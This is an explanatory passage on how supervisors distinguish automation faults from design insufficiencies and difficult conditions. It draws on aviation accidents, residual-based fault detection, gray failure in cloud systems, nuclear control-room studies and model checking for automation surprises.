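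Design insufficiency seems the best description of the autothrottle by itself, because the design did not use the correct height available from the right altimeter to check the left one. The Dutch Safety Board traced the preference for the left altimeter to the original 737, whose designers gave priority to the captain's side. The backup also relied on the assumption that a failed altimeter would be recognised as failed. Avižienis and colleagues call such a gap a lack of failure mode coverage, which occurs when a failed component doesn't behave as the designers of the protection assumed. The aircraft as a whole malfunctioned, since it was not designed to slow towards a stall on a routine approach with a working altimeter on board.

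The crew could not have worked this out. They were flying with the right-hand autopilot, and nothing in their manuals suggested that the left altimeter affected thrust. Boeing had known since 2004 of two cases in which the same mode came on too early, at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After simulator tests, it concluded that this was not a safety problem, partly because pilots would have enough warning to step in. Safe operation therefore depended on the supervising pilots making up for a weakness that nobody had told them about.

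### Learned systems without a full specification

All three definitions assume that a design specifies what should happen. Investigators could read the autothrottle's written logic, but much of a modern robot's perception has none. Engineers train a neural network on many labelled pictures until it distinguishes pedestrians from lamp posts well enough, and nobody writes down what a pedestrian looks like. If the network then mistakes a person carrying a mattress for a parked van, it is hard to say which part of the design it departed from.

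Some departures remain easy to identify. Engineers can check whether the network on the robot is identical to the one they tested and released. If someone installed the wrong version, or a memory fault corrupted the file, that is an ordinary malfunction. Hand-written rules around the network, such as a speed limit in fog, also give a clear standard.

For the network's own judgements, the nearest thing to a specification is usually a measured error rate. Suppose that tests led the designers to expect one needless stop in every 50 kilometres. A single needless stop for a drifting plastic bag is then an error, but one that the designers accepted, so it isn't a departure from the design. If the expected rate still applied and the stops were independent, five or more needless stops in 50 kilometres would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. "As designed" can therefore be meaningful when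 applied to a hundred stops, but it means almost nothing for a single stop, which is what a supervisor usually has to judge.

The rate also holds only for streets like those in the tests. Five stops on a windy day beside a market full of plastic bags might mean that the network is sound but is working outside its operating envelope. That would be a design insufficiency, and most wrong judgements by learned systems will probably fall into that category, because there is no specification for them to violate. The category is then so broad that a supervisor learns less from it than in the case of the autothrottle.

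The problem is worse for agents built on language models, because much of their specification is a user's request in ordinary language. Reasonable people can disagree about whether an agent told to tidy a folder should have deleted the old drafts. Avižienis and colleagues remarked that failures may need judgement to identify them, and what was an awkward exception for them is normal for learned systems. Organisations can reduce the difficulty by writing down some limits in advance, such as which files an agent may delete, and treating any breach as a malfunction, whatever its origin.

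### Whether supervisors need the distinction

A practical supervisor may object that all this helps engineers who have to repair a system and lawyers who have to decide who pays, but not the person supervising it. Flight 1951 supports the objection. The Dutch Safety Board listed three actions, any of which would have let the flight continue safely if taken in time: pressing the go-around button, pushing the throttles forward and holding them there, or disconnecting the autothrottle and flying by hand. The pilots needed to notice that the speed was too low, but they didn't need to know about the left altimeter. Debating whether the autothrottle was malfunctioning or badly designed would have used up the seconds they had.

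The same accident also shows why the objection is weak. When the stall warning went off, the first officer pushed the throttles forward at once. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted him, and the autothrottle, still on and in its landing mode, pulled the levers back to idle. By the time the crew pushed them fully forward, nine seconds after the warning began, the aircraft had stalled with about 350 feet of height left. If a gust had caused the low speed, a sound autothrottle would have helped by adding thrust. This one had to be overridden or switched off. The right response depended on whether the automation was part of the problem, but not on why it was.

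A fixed drill can work without a diagnosis when one response suits every cause. For an aircraft near a stall, that response is to disconnect the autothrottle and apply full thrust. Supervisors of robots and software agents often have no such drill, because the right response depends on the cause. A robot in degraded operation needs to be left alone or given an easier route, whereas a malfunctioning one needs to be taken off the street, and a spare can finish its round.

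When the problem is a design insufficiency, sending a spare robot of the same model is useless because it will drive into the same glass door. Avižienis and colleagues similarly note that in computers, identical duplicate channels protect against independent hardware faults, but protection against a reproducible design fault requires channels with separate designs. The supervisor has to change the route for every robot of that type and inform the manufacturer.

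The objection is largely right about the first few seconds and wrong about what follows. It also overlooks the reports that supervisors make afterwards. The Dutch Safety Board found two comparable incidents shortly before the crash. In both, the pilots could not reproduce the problem on the ground, it did not return on the flight home, and they did not report it. Not reporting it would be reasonable if the cause were a passing disturbance, but the cause was a weakness in the design of the aircraft type, so other crews would meet the same problem without warning.

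## What evidence separates a fault from difficult conditions

A reading depends on the thing measured and on the instrument, so a change in the reading can come from either. The NRC report on degraded control rooms works through this for the pressurizer, the vessel that keeps up the pressure in a reactor's cooling circuit. The water level in it may or may not have fallen, and the level sensor may be accurate or may have failed low, high or in the normal range. An operator who believes the display judges only four of these eight combinations correctly. In two of those four, the sensor is broken and the operator is right by luck, for example when the sensor has failed low and the level really is low.

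To tell a fault from difficult conditions, the supervisor needs a further observation that the two would affect differently. Watching the same number for longer doesn't help much if both would keep producing it. For the crawling delivery robot, the supervisor could check the range of another robot's laser sensor on the same street. Fog would shorten that range, but a fault in the first robot would not.

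### A tank with a drifting sensor

This example adapts one from the NRC report, with invented numbers. A tank has an area of 2 square metres. Water flows in and out at the same rate, 0.10 cubic metres a minute, so the level stays constant. But the level sensor is drifting, and its reading rises by 0.05 metres every minute.

Suppose the inlet has no flow meter. The display still shows an inflow, which the software derives from the level and the outflow. A rise of 0.05 metres a minute over 2 square metres would take 0.10 cubic metres of extra water a minute. The software adds the 0.10 flowing out and displays an inflow of 0.20 cubic metres a minute.

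The operator now sees an inflow of 0.20, an outflow of 0.10 and a level rising at exactly the rate these flows would cause. Two of these figures are false, but checking the arithmetic wouldn't reveal this because the software calculated the inflow by assuming the level was right. The NRC report points out that operators learn to trust their instruments, so they are unlikely to suspect the sensor when they see a display like this.

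An operator may try to stop the apparent rise by opening the outlet until the outflow reaches 0.20, but this obvious response makes things worse. The tank is then losing 0.10 cubic metres a minute, even though the displayed level holds steady and both flows read 0.20. If the water was a metre deep when the operator opened the outlet, the tank will be empty in 20 minutes.

Now suppose the inlet does have a flow meter, which reads 0.10. According to the two flow meters, the amount of water in the tank isn't changing. According to the level sensor, it is growing by 0.10 cubic metres a minute. The gap is a residual, the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts from other measurements:

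residual = area × rise in level − (inflow − outflow) = 2 × 0.05 − (0.10 − 0.10) = 0.10

If the instruments were sound and the tank had no leaks, the residual would be zero. Opening the outlet doesn't hide the problem this time, because 2 × 0 − (0.10 − 0.20) is still 0.10.

### Detecting a problem and locating it

A residual of 0.10 shows that something is wrong, but not what. At least three problems besides a drifting sensor would produce the same readings: water may be leaking into the tank through a valve that doesn't close properly, the inflow meter may be showing half the true flow, or the outlet may be blocked and its meter stuck at 0.10. In each of these cases the water really is rising and the tank will eventually overflow, whereas with a drifting sensor only the level reading rises.

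A second water-level sensor helps narrow down the cause. If it shows a steady level, the first sensor is probably drifting. The second sensor could be stuck instead, but the flow meters also indicate a steady level, so more than one thing would have to be wrong. If both sensors show the same rise, the water is almost certainly rising, and the operator still has to determine whether there is a leak or one of the two flow meters is wrong. The second sensor has to be independent of the first, because two sensors on the same faulty power supply might drift together.

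In engineering, "detection" means finding out that a fault has occurred, and "isolation" means finding out where it is (Varga, 2017, *Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide*). Both depend on redundancy, which is having more information than is needed to calculate the unknown quantities. A duplicate sensor provides redundancy. An equation that predicts what a sensor should read also provides it, and engineers call this analytical redundancy. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) gives an example with three equations and two unknowns, which leaves one equation for a residual. The tank without an inlet meter has no redundancy, because the software uses the tank's only equation to calculate the inflow.

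*Design of Linear Residual Generators for Combined Fault Detection and Estimation* (2025) describes a bank of residuals for isolating faults, in which each residual responds to one fault and is unaffected by the other faults. The difference between the tank's two level readings comes close to being such a residual. It grows if either sensor drifts, but stays at zero if there is a leak or a bad flow meter.

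Designers can also search in advance for faults that operators will confuse with real events. The NRC report describes a 2008 proposal by Kim and Seong to run a plant simulator through the most worrying accidents, then through various sensor failures, and compare the patterns on the displays. Where a sensor failure produces nearly the same pattern as an accident, an operator could mistake the bad sensor for an accident. This comparison takes a lot of work in a modern control room, so the report suggests that designers might apply such methods only to the displays and actions that matter most for safety.

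### Thresholds and conditions outside the model

In practice, residuals are rarely exactly zero. If each level reading in the tank can be wrong by a centimetre, two readings taken a minute apart may show a change of 2 centimetres that never happened, which gives a false residual of 0.04. The alarm threshold has to be at least that high to avoid false alarms. The drift of 5 centimetres a minute would still trigger the alarm, but a drift one-tenth as fast would not, because its residual is only 0.01. If the software compares readings ten minutes apart instead, the largest false residual falls to 0.004, so the threshold can be set low enough to detect the slow drift, though the operator has to wait longer to find out about it.

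According to *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019), a detector should guarantee that any sufficiently large fault pushes the residual over the threshold, whatever the disturbances and noise. This guarantee doesn't cover small faults. *Distributionally Robust Fault Detection Trade-off Design with Prior Fault Information* (2024) adds that uncertain disturbances lead to both false alarms and missed faults. How far to trust an alarm also depends on how common faults are.

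Disturbances are harder to tell from faults than noise is. The equation for the tank assumes that water enters only through the inlet. If a gutter overflows into the tank during a storm, the residual rises even though every instrument works. Varga's example of an unmeasured disturbance is wind turbulence acting on an aircraft. A large residual means that the system's behavior doesn't match the model, and unusual weather can cause this as easily as a broken part can. These false alarms are therefore most likely when the supervisor is already busy with the weather.

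Engineers can measure the disturbance and add it to the model, for example by putting a flow meter on the gutter. If they can't measure it, they can choose a residual that it doesn't affect. For example, rain raises both level readings equally, so the difference between them stays at zero. But a leak into the tank also raises both equally, so engineers couldn't detect it from this residual. If a harmless condition doesn't affect a residual, a fault that changes the readings in the same way won't affect it either.

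A mismatch between the delivery robot's laser and radar readings can mean either fog or a faulty laser sensor, because fog affects radar much less than it affects laser light. If the robot has two laser sensors, comparing them is more useful, because fog shortens the range of both and a fault usually affects only one.

### Active testing

A supervisor can also make a change with a known effect and see whether the effect appears. In the tank, shutting the inlet should make the level fall by 0.05 metres a minute, and shutting only the outlet should make it rise by 0.05. This table gives the results in metres a minute for the four possible explanations, assuming only one is true and nothing else changes during the test.

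| Explanation | Second level sensor, before any test | First level sensor, inlet shut | First level sensor, outlet shut |
|---|---|---|---|
| First level sensor drifts | Steady | Steady | Rises 0.10 |
| Water leaks into the tank | Rises 0.05 | Steady | Rises 0.10 |
| Inflow meter shows half the true flow | Rises 0.05 | Falls 0.05 | Rises 0.10 |
| Outlet is blocked and its meter is stuck | Rises 0.05 | Steady | Rises 0.05 |

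Each row is different, so the second sensor and the two tests together identify the cause. Without the second sensor, neither test can distinguish a drifting sensor from a leak, because the first level sensor gives the same readings in both cases. A test is useless if every explanation predicts the same result, so it helps to work out what each one predicts before running the test.

The result can also mislead. In another example from the NRC report, an operator acts to raise the pressurizer level and sees no change. The operator may conclude that a pump or valve has failed when the level is rising but the sensor is faulty. A missing response shows only that something between the command and the display is broken.

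Tests can have side effects too. Shutting the outlet of a tank that really is filling up brings it closer to overflowing. A test should be brief and easy to reverse, and some systems can't be disturbed at all. The delivery robot is fairly safe to test. Its supervisor can have it face a wall known to be 3 metres away, which a working sensor should detect in all but the thickest fog. If the readings are still erratic, the sensor is the likely cause. With a software agent, the operator can set a task whose answer they already know.

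### Gray failure

Sometimes two observers of the same system disagree about whether it is working. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) studied this in Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. The paper defines gray failure as when at least one user, which can be a person or another program, observes that a system is unhealthy while the system's own monitor observes that it is healthy.

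Many monitors rely on a heartbeat, a regular signal that shows a program is still running. If the part of the program that answers requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, the monitor shows the program as healthy even though users get no answers. In one kind of incident at Azure, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had severe network problems, for example because of a software bug. Their heartbeats reached the monitor through another program on the same physical computer, bypassing the faulty network connection, so Azure took no action until a customer complained.

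A disagreement between a monitor and a user is similar to a residual, since two reports on the same system should match and don't. The user's report usually deserves more weight on whether the service works, because the monitor may be checking something else. If a robot's status light is green and three customers have called about missing parcels, the supervisor should investigate. But the complaints don't show whether the cause is a fault or difficult conditions.

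Confusing a fault with difficult conditions can do a lot of damage, as in another Azure incident that Huang and colleagues describe. A storage server was running out of capacity, but a bug prevented the program that decided where to store data from detecting this. The program kept sending data until the server crashed. Restarting often fixes a crashed program, but here it freed no capacity, so the server crashed again. Eventually the monitor classified the server as beyond repair and took it out of service. That increased the pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way.

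Gray failures tend to worsen. At first the system suppresses minor faults, then users notice a problem that the monitor misses, and finally the system stops and everyone notices. Huang and colleagues suggest monitoring several signs of health rather than just a heartbeat, and sending test requests that imitate what users do. They warn that too many test requests can strain a system already running poorly.

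Huang and colleagues claim that gray failure is behind most cloud incidents, but they base this on their own experience and give no count. Still, the problem has lasted. Seven years later, Li and Huang presented case studies from Azure in a conference talk, *Gray Failure* (2024).

### Comparison with sister systems

If one robot in a fleet slows down and the others on the same street don't, it probably has a fault of its own. If they all slow down together, a shared cause is more likely than separate breakdowns. That cause could be difficult conditions, such as fog, or a fault, such as a bad software update that all of them installed overnight.

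To tell whether the update or the fog is slowing the robots, the supervisor needs to compare robots that share one possible cause but not the other. Suppose half the fleet has installed the update. If the update is to blame, the updated robots will be slow in every district and the rest will drive normally, even on the foggy street. If fog is to blame, both groups will be slow on that street and normal elsewhere. The supervisor can't make this comparison if the operator updates every robot on the same night.

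Huang and colleagues used a similar method at Azure, where a storage or network fault could crash a virtual machine and make the machine itself look faulty. Without clear evidence, the teams responsible for different parts sometimes blamed one another. The engineers collected data on disk failures from many virtual machines and mapped the failures onto the network's layout, which let them trace many of them to overloaded storage or to a network switch that had restarted unexpectedly.

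A single faulty part can also slow everything down. In a typical data centre, each request goes to many servers, and the traffic to each server passes through one of several central switches. If a request goes to 20 servers, each through one of four switches chosen at random, the chance that it uses a particular switch at least once is 1 − (3/4)^20, or 99.7%. A switch that starts losing data without stopping completely therefore affects nearly every request. The slowdown looks like general overload, but adding switches would only add more parts that can fail in this way.

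The cause may also lie outside the component that looks faulty. *Fail-slow at Scale* (2018) collected 101 reports of hardware that still worked but ran far below its expected speed. In one case, processors ran at half speed because they weren't getting enough power. New processors would have been just as slow, but checking whether other machines on the same power supply had also slowed could have helped identify the cause. Engineers and operators wrote these reports from memory, so the collection shows that such cases occur but is a poor guide to how often they do.

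*MeshHeal* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to groups of language-model agents. Even a healthy agent gives some wrong answers, so only a sustained drop in quality counts as a gray failure. Agents with the same skills score one another's work, and the software compares each agent's scores with those of healthy neighbours. It stops giving ordinary work to an agent that keeps falling short, then tests it occasionally to see whether it has recovered. When some agents were degraded, the system answered 83.9% of benchmark questions correctly, compared with 80.7% for the best alternative.

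Chen and colleagues created the failures by switching agents to a weaker model, and failures that arise naturally may be harder to recognise. The method would presumably also be less reliable if all the agents got worse together, for instance because they used the same model provider, since each would look normal compared with its neighbours. A supervisor who judges robots only against one another has the same problem, so it helps to have a fixed standard as well, such as the fleet's usual speed in clear weather.

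Control room operators also compare systems. Slides from IFE (2023), the Norwegian institute that hosts the Halden Reactor Project, summarise how nuclear operators said they would recognise a cyberattack. They would first assume a technical failure, but several failures in unrelated systems would make them suspect something other than a mechanical fault.

### How two crews at Halden found bad indications

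The Halden Reactor Project ran a simulator study of how nuclear crews deal with missing or false readings during an accident. Kaarstad, Nystad and McDonald reported it in two 2019 conference papers, which the NRC report summarises. Two crews each went through five scenarios. One scenario had no instrument failures, two had a medium degree of missing or false readings, and two had a high degree. The failures occurred during accidents such as a steam generator tube rupture, in which water from the reactor's cooling circuit leaks into the steam system. The researchers rated the crews' performance, interviewed them afterwards, and asked them how complex the scenarios were and how much they trusted the displays.

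The crews noticed the bad indications in most scenarios but not all. Typically, someone pointed out a suspicious reading to the whole crew, who then checked it against other instruments. Sometimes they also tested the reading, for example by opening a valve that should have changed it, and saw that it didn't change as expected. When they missed a bad indication, they were concentrating on parts of the accident that didn't depend on it, or on the details of the procedure they were following.

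In most cases, the instrument failures confused crews at first and made the scenario take longer to manage, and crews that had noticed something wrong still needed time to work out what it was. Crews that hadn't noticed had trouble forming an overall picture of the accident. The failures also led crews to use the wrong procedures.

The Halden study had only two crews, too few for statistics, and the researchers analysed the results qualitatively. The study can't show how often professional crews miss a bad reading, or whether a different crew would have done better. But most other research on this question used students and very simple simulated plants, a weakness that, according to the NRC report, the Halden study doesn't share. A remote supervisor who works alone may also find it hard to adopt the crews' habit of raising doubts aloud.

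Operators trusted the displays less when information was wrong than when it was missing. This seems reasonable, because operators can see which reading they have lost when a gauge is blank, but finding that a gauge is wrong gives them a reason to doubt the others, including the ones they would use to check it.

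## Automation surprise

The crews at Halden began checking their instruments when someone noticed a reading that looked wrong. Surprise often prompts a supervisor to look for a fault, but machines that are working as designed can also surprise people. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, take the term "automation surprise" from a 1997 handbook chapter they wrote with Charles Billings. They use it for situations in which an aircraft's automatic flight system surprises the crew by doing something or failing to do it. More generally, an automation surprise is any event in which an automated system behaves differently than its supervisor expected.

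### Surprise, malfunction, mode confusion and startle

An event is a surprise if the supervisor did not expect it and a malfunction if it violates the design specification, so either can occur without the other. *Models of Automation Surprise* (De Boer and Dekker, 2017) quotes an airline pilot about entering a new approach into the flight computer when the crew is already on the approach to a runway. The aircraft may then fly back to the point where the approach begins. The pilot wrote that the reason is clear, but the maneuver is still surprising for a fraction of a second.

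On Turkish Airlines flight 1951, an altimeter fault reduced thrust to idle, which did not surprise the crew at first because they expected idle thrust at that point. A supervisor who investigates only surprises would miss a fault like this one. Treating every surprise as a fault would also be a mistake, because it would send sound aircraft for repair.

Mode confusion, one cause of automation surprise, arises when a system is in a different mode from the one its operator assumes (Rushby, 2002, *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*). A mode is a setting that changes how the system behaves, such as the cruise or landing mode of a flight computer. A pilot can be confused about the mode for ten minutes before anything unexpected happens, or can land without ever discovering the mistake.

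Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a loud alarm. An alarm can startle a pilot who knew it was coming, and an aircraft that drifts slowly off course can surprise a crew without startling them. Startle also passes by itself, while a surprised supervisor stays puzzled until they find an explanation.

### Where surprises come from

Trippe and Mauro (2015), in *Understanding Automation Surprise*, reason that pilots combine information about the aircraft with a mental model to predict what it will do next. If the prediction is wrong, then either the information or the model was wrong. This covers five common sources of surprise:

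- The system changes mode without a command from the crew. Woods and Sarter call this an indirect mode change, which may depend on the system's internal logic, on sensed conditions, or on how it interprets something the pilot did for another reason.
- The system's response depends on a hidden state, so that the same button has different effects at different times.
- Feedback is weak. Pilots told Woods and Sarter, in effect, that changes can creep in unless you stare at the display.
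- A sensor fails undetected, and both the automation and the crew receive false information.
- The supervisor's mental model is wrong, even though all the information is correct.

These sources of surprise often combine. Woods and Sarter found that surprise is most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction and gives weak feedback about what it is doing, and its users have gaps in their mental models of it.

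Weak feedback also delays the surprise. In most of the cases that Woods and Sarter studied, crews noticed the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have started to descend, rather than from the displays. By then, the misunderstanding may have begun several minutes earlier, and the crew may not have enough time to recover.

### An altitude the autopilot did not hold

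Rushby analyses a surprise from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in simulators of the DC-9 and MD-88 airliners. The surprise involved two autopilot settings, pitch mode and altitude capture. The pitch mode determines how the aircraft climbs, for example at a chosen vertical speed or airspeed. If the pilot arms altitude capture, the aircraft levels off at the altitude set on a dial; otherwise it keeps climbing.

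The captain had permission to climb to 5,000 feet. He set the dial, which armed altitude capture, and started to climb at about 2,000 feet a minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he switched to climbing at a constant airspeed. Three seconds later, the autopilot automatically entered a separate pitch mode for levelling off smoothly, which disarmed altitude capture. A tenth of a second after that, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet a minute.

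Turning the wheel switched the autopilot from its levelling-off mode back to vertical speed mode, but altitude capture was now off. The aircraft climbed through 5,000 feet, and the captain said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet.

Nothing had broken, and the captain's explanation was wrong. Altitude capture had armed and started, and then his own adjustment cancelled it. If he had reported his explanation after a real flight, mechanics would have looked for a fault that didn't exist. The only sign that such an adjustment could now cancel the capture was a small window on the display changing from "ALT" to blank, and the captain had a tenth of a second to notice it.

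### Searching a design for surprises

Designers can look for automation surprises before anyone flies the aircraft. Rushby describes the autopilot and the pilot's beliefs about it as two state machines, which are sets of possible states with rules for moving between them. A program called a model checker then tries every possible sequence of events, looking for one after which the pilot's beliefs don't match the autopilot's state.

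His example needs only three variables: the pitch mode, which has four possible values, whether altitude capture is armed, and whether the pilot expects the aircraft to level off. There are therefore at most 4 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations. The pilot's belief follows a simple rule: once armed, altitude capture stays on until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot switches it off. The real autopilot will level off if altitude capture is armed or if it is already in its levelling-off mode. The two agree if this statement is true:

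pilot expects to level off = (capture is armed) or (pitch mode is levelling off)

The program found a sequence of three events that makes it false:

| Event | Pitch mode | Capture armed? | Will the aircraft level off? | Does the pilot expect it to? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | No |
| Pilot arms altitude capture | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Aircraft nears the chosen altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
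| Pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | **No** | **Yes** |

This is essentially what happened to the captain. The search took 0.24 seconds on a late-1990s computer. The problem is easy to miss because, in the third row, the armed setting has changed but the aircraft is still going to level off, so the pilot's belief remains correct until the next action.

Leveson and Palmer had already found this problem by examining a formal description of the autopilot by hand. They suggested keeping altitude capture armed until the aircraft is holding the altitude. Rushby ran the search on a version with this repair and found a new surprise. A pilot who told the aircraft to hold its current altitude during the climb would now disarm altitude capture without expecting to.

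Rushby undid that part of the repair and searched again. The program found that if a pilot pressed the capture button a second time to cancel the levelling off, the aircraft would level off anyway. He changed the design so that the button had no effect at that stage, and the search found no further disagreement. Repairing one surprise had created another, so the search is worth repeating after every change.

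The method can also test what happens when people forget. Rushby added a rule that reversed the pilot's belief at random moments, and the search found many surprises. He then added a light showing whether altitude capture was armed, and assumed that the pilot looked at it before every action. With the light and the repaired autopilot, none of the pilot's actions led to a surprise.

Real pilots in a simulator can try only a small fraction of the possible sequences. Model checking covers all of them, but uses a much simpler model of the pilot. Nobody can observe a pilot's mental model directly, so Rushby used a plausible one, and he did not know whether his description of the autopilot matched the real MD-88. A search like this shows that a surprise is possible if a pilot holds certain beliefs, but not how many pilots hold them. It also doesn't cover problems with attention or with recalling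 the right mental model.

Some designs make it impossible to predict what certain actions will do, so a better mental model wouldn't help. In discussing such designs, Rushby mentions an autopilot then in service, described by Degani and Heymann. If two internal states look the same on the display but respond differently to the same button, even a pilot who knows the design perfectly has to guess. Gelman, Feigh and Rushby later combined model checking with simulation to find such problems early in design, in *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* (2013).

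### How often surprises happen

De Boer and Hurts (2017), in *Automation surprise*, surveyed 200 Dutch airline pilots and estimated that each experienced about three automation surprises a year. The median pilot flew 28 flights a month, so this is roughly one surprise every 110 flights. Fewer than 10% of the surprises they reviewed led to an undesired aircraft state, such as a wrong speed or altitude. De Boer and Dekker, who used the same survey, report aircraft damage in only one case.

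De Boer and Hurts estimated that an event serious enough to report happens to each pilot once every one to three years. Surprises were more common among pilots with less flying experience, in more complex flight control modes and during duty periods of more than eight hours. The figure of three surprises a year is approximate because the pilots relied on memory and volunteered for the survey, and those who had recently had a surprise may have been keener to take part.

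In another study published in 2017, researchers asked 202 airline pilots to explain five events in which aircraft automation behaved unexpectedly. The share who gave a complete and correct explanation ranged from 19% to 86%, depending on the event, and fell as the automation became more complex. It was not related to the pilots' flight experience, their experience with automation or where they had learned to use it.

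This seems to conflict with the finding that experienced pilots have fewer surprises. Perhaps pilots learn from experience what an aircraft usually does but not why. That would prevent many surprises but wouldn't help them much to diagnose the rest. The studies measured different things, so this explanation is only a guess. If it is right, a supervisor who is rarely surprised may still be poor at telling a fault from designed behaviour.

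Trippe and Mauro found 558 reports that mentioned automation among those US airline crews had submitted to a national safety database in 2012. In 234 of these, the automatic flight system had surprised the pilots. In 64% of those 234, the aircraft's speed or position had changed substantially before the crew noticed. More than half of the surprises occurred during arrival and approach, when controllers often change a flight's instructions.

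Trippe and Mauro could identify what set off the surprise in 213 cases. It was a pilot's action in 66% and the automatic flight system or other equipment in 24%. In 52% of the cases set off by a pilot's action, the pilot was trying to follow an instruction from air traffic control, and in another 20% the pilot was dealing with an equipment problem. Equipment trouble therefore played a part in about 37% of the 213 surprises, including those that equipment set off directly.

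The 37% figure is uncertain because the pilots rarely knew whether a component had failed. Many wrote that they had contacted maintenance, but few reported what the mechanics found. Pilots also choose which events to report, and they probably report a deviation more often if a controller has seen it. The figure therefore isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that a surprised pilot is dealing with a fault.

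Pilots could sometimes recover without switching the automation off. In the 200 cases where Trippe and Mauro could compare the level of automation before and after the surprise, pilots took manual control in 45% and used some automation to recover in the other 55%.

### Complacency or ordinary sensemaking

Psychologists disagree about why automation surprises happen. In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, people who work with reliable automation come to trust it too much, check it less and lose track of what is going on, so a surprise is largely a failure of individual attention. Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed instead that crews continually fit what they see into their current understanding and revise that understanding when the mismatch becomes too large, which makes surprise a normal part of making sense of a complicated situation.

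What an airline should do depends on which explanation is right. If complacency is the main cause, people need to get better at resisting it, but if sensemaking is, they need clearer systems and practice with ambiguous information. De Boer and Dekker used the Dutch survey to compare the two explanations on trust, discovery and causes.

The complacency model implies that even one surprise may greatly reduce trust. Of the 180 pilots who described a surprise, 59% reported no change in their trust, and only 9% reported a reduction of 4 or more on a six-point scale. This is probably the best evidence against the model, but it isn't decisive, because a pilot who quickly understands why the aircraft turned back has no reason to trust it less, whichever explanation is right.

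De Boer and Dekker also argued that complacent pilots would need a colleague or an alarm to alert them. In the survey, 89% of pilots said they had noticed the surprise themselves, 7% credited an alerting system, 5% the other pilot, and none air traffic control. But the survey asked pilots about the last time they had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and people who say this have usually noticed the problem themselves. In the incident reports that Trippe and Mauro studied, controllers noticed the problem before the pilots, or at the same time, in 20% of cases.

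The evidence about causes is the weakest. Pilots could name several causes for their last surprise, and 63% included a system malfunction. De Boer and Dekker thought most of these pilots had misunderstood the system, because airliners must meet strict certification requirements, so they counted the answers as evidence for sensemaking. They may be right, but they did not check whether anything had failed in the events the pilots described. They therefore assumed that pilots mistake designed behaviour for a fault, rather than testing it.

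The remaining answers don't clearly favour sensemaking either. De Boer and Dekker report that pilots named a lack of knowledge about the aircraft's systems in 19% of cases and too much trust in 12%, but these percentages may be shares of different totals. The 12% is 38 of the 315 causes that pilots named, and 38 is 21% of the 180 surprises. The 63% must be a share of surprises, because 63% of 315 would be more answers than there were surprises. If the 19% is also a share of surprises, pilots blamed too much trust slightly more often than lack of knowledge.

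De Boer and Dekker also found that answers about trust and discovery were not spread evenly across the available options. Neither model predicts an even spread, so this result doesn't support one over the other. De Boer and Dekker acknowledge that pilots may misremember events or give themselves too much credit for noticing them. The survey shows that many pilots continue to trust automation after it surprises them. How much complacency contributes to surprises remains unclear from the survey, and complacent pilots might not be aware of their complacency.

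### Air France flight 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French air accident investigation agency BEA, concluded that ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes used to measure airspeed. The captain had left the cockpit a few minutes before the blockage. One copilot was flying, and the other was monitoring.

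The table shows the main events from the first false reading to the return of the stall warning. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. The classifications are based on the definitions of fault and design used so far and are not the BEA's.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Fault or design | What the crew could see or hear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Ice probably blocks the probes, and the measured speeds become false | False readings caused by conditions; nothing has broken permanently | The speed on the left display drops from about 275 to 60 knots, and the standby display follows |
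| 02:10:05 | The autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnect | Designed response to inconsistent speeds | The disconnection; the pilot flying says he has the controls |
| Moments later | The flight controls change to "alternate law" | Designed response to inconsistent speeds | A message, which the other pilot mentions at 02:10:16 |
| Next 45 seconds | The pilot flying raises the nose; the aircraft climbs and loses speed | Crew action | The nose angle and rising altitude; the other pilot asks him several times to descend |
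| 02:10:36 | The left speed display recovers, and the other two follow about half a minute later | The false readings end | 223 knots on the left; later, about 185 knots on all three displays |
| 02:10:51 | The stall warning sounds for 54 seconds | Designed behaviour, and correct | The warning |
| About 02:11:45 | The measured speeds become invalid, and the stall warning stops | Designed cut-off, inadequate for this situation | No valid speeds and no warning, while the altitude falls by about 10,000 feet a minute |
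| About 02:12:17 | The pilot flying lowers the nose; the speeds return, and the warning starts again | The same cut-off | A stall warning that returns just as he makes the right correction |

The false speed readings were the closest thing to a fault in this sequence, and they lasted about a minute. The aircraft hit the sea more than four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. If the probes' ice protection met its specification, the blockage was a design insufficiency. The disconnection was degraded operation, because the autopilot disconnected when it no longer had consistent speed readings.

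Flight 447 was almost the reverse of flight 1951, in which a false reading went undetected and the automation stayed on. Flight 447's autopilot failed obviously, as Bainbridge recommended, and the crew noticed at once. The monitoring pilot said "we've lost the speeds" 11 seconds later. This awareness did not help them much, because they never connected the loss of speeds with the procedure for unreliable speeds.

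A control law is the set of rules that converts the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. Under normal law, the computers keep the aircraft from stalling even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law removes that protection, so the same movement can stall the aircraft. The monitoring pilot read out the change to alternate law, but the recordings can't show whether the pilot flying understood what it meant for his nose-up commands.

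The crew also had no direct display of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. The nose angle was a poor substitute. In the last recorded values, the nose was 16 degrees above the horizon, which might suggest a climb, but the aircraft was moving forward at 107 knots and falling at 10,912 feet a minute, or about 108 knots. It was therefore descending at about 45 degrees, so its angle of attack, ignoring wind, was roughly 60 degrees. The instruments showed the altitude falling rapidly, but the crew had to combine this with the nose angle to recognise a stall.

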